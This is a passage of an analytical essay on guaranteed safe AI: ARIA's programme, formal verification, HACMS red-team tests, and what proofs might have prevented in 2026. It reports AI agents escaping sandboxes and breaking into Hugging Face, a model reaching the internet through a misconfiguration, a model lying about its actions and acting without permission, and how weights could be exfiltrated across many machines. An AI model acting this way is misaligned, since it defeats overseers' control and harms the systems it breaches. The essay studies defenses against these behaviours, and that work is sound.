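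By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had tried to build one, so Hatfield-Dodds looked likely to win at the first deadline.

### Why a lock?

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and Goldhaber agreed that it was a crux for many parts of the agenda. The lock is small and cheap, but verifying it would involve most of what critics doubt can be done. Somebody would have to define picking, model how the metal parts move, and allow for imperfect manufacture, and the lock would have to withstand intelligent attackers who can handle it.

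An ordinary door lock has a row of spring-loaded pins, and the right key lifts each one to the height at which the cylinder can turn. A lock with five pins and six possible heights for each has 7,776 possible keys. But no factory lines up the pins perfectly, so when a lock picker twists the cylinder slightly, one pin jams before the others. She lifts that pin until she feels it give, then finds the next one that jams, so she tries at most about 30 heights instead of 7,776 keys.

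Omohundro would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks whether the key is right. The attacker could touch only the reader, which would contain no information about the correct key, so she could no longer pick the lock one pin at a time.

She could still try every key. At ten seconds each, 1,000 keys would take less than three hours. One commenter asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Such a device could try all 1,000 combinations. The designers could defeat it by allowing a million keys, which would take nearly four months to try, but they would have to notice the problem first. The bettors left the definition of picking to the arbiter. Another commenter agreed with this choice, because finding a good definition is a large part of the work the bet is meant to test.

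If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, the result will provide very little evidence about whether anybody could have. He had been willing to discuss a bet that counted only if somebody registered an attempt, but the final terms don't require an attempt. A successful attack would provide more evidence, especially if it showed whether the attacker had used a tool missing from the definition or a property of the metal missing from the model.

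A lock that experts could not defeat would be good evidence that a proof about a physical device can hold against intelligent opponents. It would not show that anyone could model a power grid, let alone a person's response to an AI. The lock also has one simple function, and people can agree fairly easily on what it should do.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA now says the original aim was to show that advanced AI could deliver real economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and another would develop AI systems able to use them. A third would apply the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

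ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI systems. It first funded teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that he probably would not have selected any team, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked whether to stop the competition immediately.

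ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. It later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had effectively been running the programme with him, became director. The new plan, from May 2026, starts with cybersecurity.

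ARIA describes one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of its processes, and is now working with companies to build and test products. This groundwork is useful, but it hasn't yet produced a guarantee that anyone has checked against real deliveries.

### What the change says about the idea

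ARIA's new plan gives two reasons for the change: AI progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

On a favourable reading of the first reason, AI became good at proofs, as advocates had predicted, before ARIA had paid anyone to make it happen, so spending £18 million to develop the same skills would have been wasteful. Progress in theorem proving during 2026 supports Dalrymple's judgement.

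On a less favourable reading, ARIA cancelled the parts of the programme that would have tested what critics doubt. The new focus is on software, and Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson never denied that people can verify software. Proofs that are easier to produce should have helped with physical applications too, yet ARIA put those off. Dalrymple said that AI may change society sooner than he had thought, and that engineers get feedback much faster in information technology. Those are sensible reasons to start with software, but he comes close to accepting Dickson's view that guarantees about the physical world won't arrive in time for the first serious threats.

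The second reason is political. It weakens the case for relying on a gatekeeper, which protects people only from the AI systems it controls, but it doesn't bear on whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA gave a related explanation for dropping the physical applications. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says that progress has since shown the assumption to be false.

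ARIA's change of course is weak evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems are possible, because ARIA stopped before trying to build the general-purpose gatekeeper. It is stronger evidence about timing, since people with strong reasons to continue decided that the original plan was too slow. The change also means the programme will probably produce less evidence on the main dispute than the original plan would have. Power grids and medical devices remain on the list of possible uses, and ARIA is considering another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that year.

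### Eight weeks at a time

The cybersecurity work does come with a demanding test. ARIA's call for proposals set aside £20 million for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each team builds a component and verifies it against a stated specification and a stated kind of attacker.
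2. For one week, an independent "red team", which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break in.
3. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target.

ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. By mid-October 2026, ARIA said it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. That list may not be final, because a further round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, though ARIA may choose to fund nobody in a given round. In early December, ARIA still said on its page for applicants that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months".

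A team that started on 1 September 2026 has time for about eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. Suppose all eight projects complete eight cycles and the red team never breaks in. If those 64 attacks were random and independent, ARIA could say with 95% confidence that a similar attack would succeed less than about 5% of the time. That would be an impressive record, but it wouldn't cover attacks by criminals and governments who spend longer than a week on a target.

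The red team's successes could be more informative than its failures, because each report should show whether the flaw was in the specification, in the unverified software around the component, or in an assumption about how people would use it. ARIA expects some such flaws and says this is why it is hiring attackers. The claims exclude phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as leaks through a chip's power consumption. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

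### A messaging app and two open problems

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his team was verifying Signal, an encrypted messaging service used by millions of people, and that it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". The following April, the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark's group works with, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced "Signal Shot". *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the community to verify both the Signal protocol (the rules for exchanging keys and encrypting messages) and the app. Bhargavan said his company, Cryspen, intended to contribute its tools and expertise. The open invitation, coming five months after Tegmark's talk, suggests that most of the work was still to be done.

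A verified Signal would be a good test of whether verification scales, because the app changes often and has to work with unverified code. It would be a much weaker test of whether the world outside the software can be modelled. In March 2025, the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. The encryption worked, and the journalist received the messages because he was in the group. A proof about the protocol would not have prevented this, and it's hard to see what specification would have, since the app has no way to check whom its users meant to invite.

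Two of the challenge problems in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper deal more directly with the physical world. One is to prove that a device would detect all tampering, and the other is to prove limits on the probability of a bad outcome. Neither appears to have a general solution. The lock would be a modest step towards solving the tampering problem, because its designers would have to consider every tool of a certain kind, though not drills, acid or X-rays.

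### How much different results should change minds

How much a result should change someone's belief in a claim depends on how much more or less likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that engineers could build a provably unpickable lock with today's methods. Suppose also that few people are interested in building one, so there is a 90% chance that no qualifying lock appears by the deadline even if the claim is true, compared with 99% if it is false. If the deadline passes without a qualifying lock, she should lower her estimate only to about 48%.

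Suppose a verified lock appears and the experts fail to pick it. If she had put the chance of this at 5% were the claim true and 0.5% were it false, she should raise her estimate that the claim is true from 50% to about 91%. Her opinion about guarantees for general AI should change much less, because the lock could succeed even if nobody can specify harm or model human behaviour.

The results below would be more informative about the wider dispute. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

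| Result | Claim it would strengthen or weaken | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| A large verified system survives years of open attack | Strengthens the claim that proof can secure software people depend on | A lot if AI did most of the work, since cost is the main doubt. Very little for general AI, because critics already accept that people can verify software. |
| Engineers prove a useful, non-vacuous bound for a physical system, and it holds through a flood, a heatwave or an attack | Weakens Dickson's claim that such guarantees are out of reach in the near term | A lot for similar systems, such as grids and waterworks. Moderately for the hope of covering most uses with many narrow applications, and more if the next system takes much less work. |
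| Somebody comes to harm inside the verified envelope, meaning that the system met its specification and nothing happened that the model ruled out | Strengthens the claim that people cannot specify safety well enough | A little after one failure, since both sides expect some. A lot if serious failures continue after experts and AI tools have searched the specification for holes. |
| AI can prove almost anything people state formally, but building and checking world models stays slow | Weakens the forecast that AI will make complete guarantees affordable in time | Moderately on the evidence of late 2026, which already points this way, although nobody has measured modelling well. A lot if a controlled comparison found that AI assistants barely helped engineers to build accurate models. |

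## What the research is worth if full guarantees never arrive

Funders have to choose what to support before anyone knows whether a general AI can have the guarantees that advocates want. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of projects that gives people the best feasible protection at each stage of AI progress. She wants guaranteed safe AI to be a critical part of it. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a portfolio is "really valuable in such a new field" and would include verification. They disagree about how much verification can achieve and what it should displace, and neither says what percentage of the portfolio it should get.

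Advocates say that partial success would still be useful, and that proofs fail in different ways from other methods. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its evaluations and make its safety training look successful, but this would not weaken a proof about the software that contains it. Proofs should also become easier to produce as AI improves. The commenter who works on GS AI but dislikes the word "guaranteed" calls the approach "antifragile to next year's language models". By contrast, a stronger model may defeat a safeguard that people tested on a weaker one.

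Hatfield-Dodds says that using AI to write verified software is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety", because learned systems will still pose risks. A recent case supports him. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways its existing evaluations had not captured. Staff discovered the failures by using the model, then paused access and built new evaluations. Someone writing a specification beforehand could easily have missed the same failures.

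### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation can spend its next £10 million on GS AI or on other alignment research. It values full success for GS AI, meaning guarantees for general AI, at 1,000 points and estimates a 1% chance of achieving it. It values partial success, such as much more secure software, at 50 points and estimates a 40% chance. The expected value of funding GS AI is 10 points from full success plus 20 from partial success, or 30 in total.

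But some of this would happen without the foundation. If companies would fund 60% of it anyway, the grant adds only 12 points. If the other alignment research would add 10 points after a similar discount, GS AI is the slightly better choice.

The table shows how many points the grant adds under different assumptions, with the chance of partial success held at 40%. GS AI is the better choice wherever the grant adds more than 10 points.

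| Chance of full success | Companies would fund 30% anyway | 60% anyway | 90% anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| 5% | 49 | 28 | 7 |

GS AI scores higher than other alignment research if companies would fund only 30%, even if full success is impossible, and lower if they would fund 90%, even with a 5% chance of full success. Whether full guarantees are achievable changes the result only in the middle column. Preventing human extinction could be worth far more than 1,000 points, but other alignment research might also help prevent it, so its 10 points would have to rise too.

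The discount for work that would have happened anyway probably varies a lot between types of work. ARIA expected the AI skills it had planned to fund to arrive anyway, which implies a discount close to 100% for that part. Companies have much less reason to pay for a public library of engineering models that their competitors could use, so the discount there is probably smaller. ARIA applies the same test when it says its programmes should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

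No published survey or funder's statement seems to rank GS AI against other alignment research. ARIA's choices are informative, but they were between verification projects.

### Hacking a drone from the inside

The best evidence for partial benefits comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a Red Team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their source code and documents, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. In one attack, the team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

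The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that prevent common memory errors. They proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team attacked for another six weeks and could not break in. The rewritten version still lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its GPS route-following ability.

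Manufacturers can rarely replace all their software, so for the next, harder test the researchers used the verified seL4 operating-system core to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, while the other held an unverified camera application and Linux, a widely used operating system.

The Red Team was given complete control of the unverified compartment. After six weeks, the hackers had not broken out of it or disrupted the flight controls. In one test they attacked from there mid-flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing engineers used a similar arrangement on a helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in the handling.

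This is strong evidence, because the attackers knew the design and started from inside the system. But they weren't allowed to attack the hardware, which the researchers assumed was correct, and the proofs did not prevent radio jamming. Six weeks without a break-in also doesn't show that a longer attack would fail.

Ammann writes that the programme established the feasibility of using formal methods to "eliminate all exploitable bugs". Fisher and colleagues, more cautiously, expected systems built with these methods to lack many of the kinds of bugs that hackers exploit, and they warn that the results apply only if the assumptions hold. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about overclaiming seems justified here, although the programme's results were impressive.

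Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify everything. They would start with components that can protect the rest of a system, such as operating-system cores, compilers and cryptography. They also point to tools that take less effort but prove less. Facebook's Infer, for example, took less than ten minutes to check a change to the company's code, but it ruled out only two kinds of error. Partial guarantees vary in scope, and researchers have already achieved some of the more limited ones.

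### Chips, waterworks and model weights

Verified hardware would remove one of the assumptions behind HACMS. Ammann thinks virtually any high-assurance application will need it. Chip makers already pay for a lot of verification, so public money may add little to that work. But they have less commercial reason to design chips that let a rival country confirm which program is running.

For infrastructure, the most useful lesson from HACMS may be that engineers can protect old systems without rewriting them. Fisher and colleagues compare this to making an old building earthquake-resistant by rebuilding its foundations. In the programme's last phase, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified component that overrode any command to leave a permitted area. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera could take the helicopter outside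 that area.

A water company could use a small verified component in the same way, to block dangerous pump settings. Its engineers would still have to know which settings are dangerous, and the component would need reliable readings. ARIA cites HACMS as the precedent for its cybersecurity work, but says proof effort has scaled poorly with system size.

AI companies could also use verified software to protect their models' weights from thieves, or from a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and a verified component lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave each machine that holds them. A thief who controlled one machine would need 100 days to copy the weights, which gives the company time to notice. A thief who controlled 200 machines could copy a different part from each and finish in half a day. The company could set a lower limit for all the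 machines together, but this could block legitimate traffic, since a service that sends a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, needs to send 2 terabytes. Limits on network traffic also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Is better security AI safety?

A commenter on Ammann's essay wrote that fixing the "sorry state of software security" would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", and later clarified that it could be part of one.

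Another answered that better security would help with *AI control*, which means getting useful work from an AI without trusting it. This is because the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the AI runs) and the monitors are software that the AI might attack. A third worried that if a developer had a well-behaved AI powerful enough to help slow down dangerous projects, someone might steal a copy and use it against that plan. This participant thought the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to keep out a determined government.

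Ammann also argues that proof has an advantage over using AI to find and fix bugs, because attackers can use the same AI to find them. She thinks verified software could let people "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely", but that is too hopeful. A proof can rule out attacks that violate the properties it covers, and attackers would then concentrate on passwords, settings, hardware and people.

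Security seems to belong in an AI safety agenda for any danger that requires breaking into or out of a system. It helps much less with an AI that causes harm using access people deliberately gave it. For example, a hospital could run a diagnostic AI on perfectly secure computers and still get bad diagnoses.

### What would proofs have prevented in 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough test of these claims. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most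 capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In tests, the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

These cases had several kinds of cause, and verified components would have helped with some much more than others:

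| Cause | Example | What verified components could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the software around the agents | The July escape | Removed the weakness, if the proof covered that software |
| Mistaken setting | The September escape | Little, unless someone had also verified the settings |
| Task that calls for hacking | The July evaluation | Nothing about the task, though a better sandbox might have contained the agents |
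| Overstepping with access the model already had | GPT-6.1 Astra in tests | Blocked only actions that someone had ruled out in advance |

The July escape is the advocates' best case. Afterward, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These repairs suggest that software weaknesses and excessive permissions both mattered. HACMS had shown that a verified core could confine skilled attackers who controlled everything in their own compartment. But a training cluster is far larger than the HACMS quadcopter, and every service the agents may use is a permitted opening in the compartment.

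In September, the network software may have worked exactly as designed, but with the wrong setting. Engineers could have used formal methods on the settings instead, to try to prove that no route led to the internet. Amazon's cloud service already offers customers a tool that analyzes their network settings this way. To catch the September mistake, such a tool would also have to model the system that turns web names into addresses, where the mistake was.

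Monitoring worked in September without a proof. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. When OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the records of the July incident, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but it was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after July. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, so OpenAI is already using substantial extra computing for a method that offers no guarantee.

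Monitoring can catch an escape even if nobody thought to specify its cause. This supports the critics' preference for spending on a range of practical safeguards. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. A proof about the sandbox would still hold in that case.

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The order takes effect in the systems that run the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. Like the kill switch discussed earlier, this mechanism would be a good component to verify.

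### Arguments that can include proofs

A *safety case* can combine proofs with monitoring, tests and other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

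In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI admitted it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The accompanying guidelines relied on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. thezvi was not sure the plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

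In a simple safety case with invented figures, a developer wants to show that a model is unlikely to reach the internet during a year of training. Its engineers identify three escape routes. They estimate a 2% chance of escape through a flaw in the sandbox software, 3% through a mistaken setting and 1% through an approved service, so the total risk is at most 6%.

A proof that removes the software flaw would lower the risk of escape to 4%. An automatic check that reduced the risk posed by settings to 0.5% would lower the total to 3.5%, so the developer should probably do the check first unless the proof is much cheaper. Doing both would leave 1.5%. If a monitor then stopped nine out of ten escapes before they did harm, the remaining risk of a harmful escape would be 0.15%.

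This calculation uses the threat modelling Hatfield-Dodds recommends, because someone has to list the routes. It also gives the proof a clear purpose. But it is only as reliable as the list and the estimates, and an overlooked fourth route could matter more than the other three.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found its safety case riddled with errors. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues criticise the way alignment researchers have used safety cases so far. A proof-checker will reject an invalid step in a safety case's formal proofs, but the rest of the case needs reviewers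 who are independent enough to reject it.
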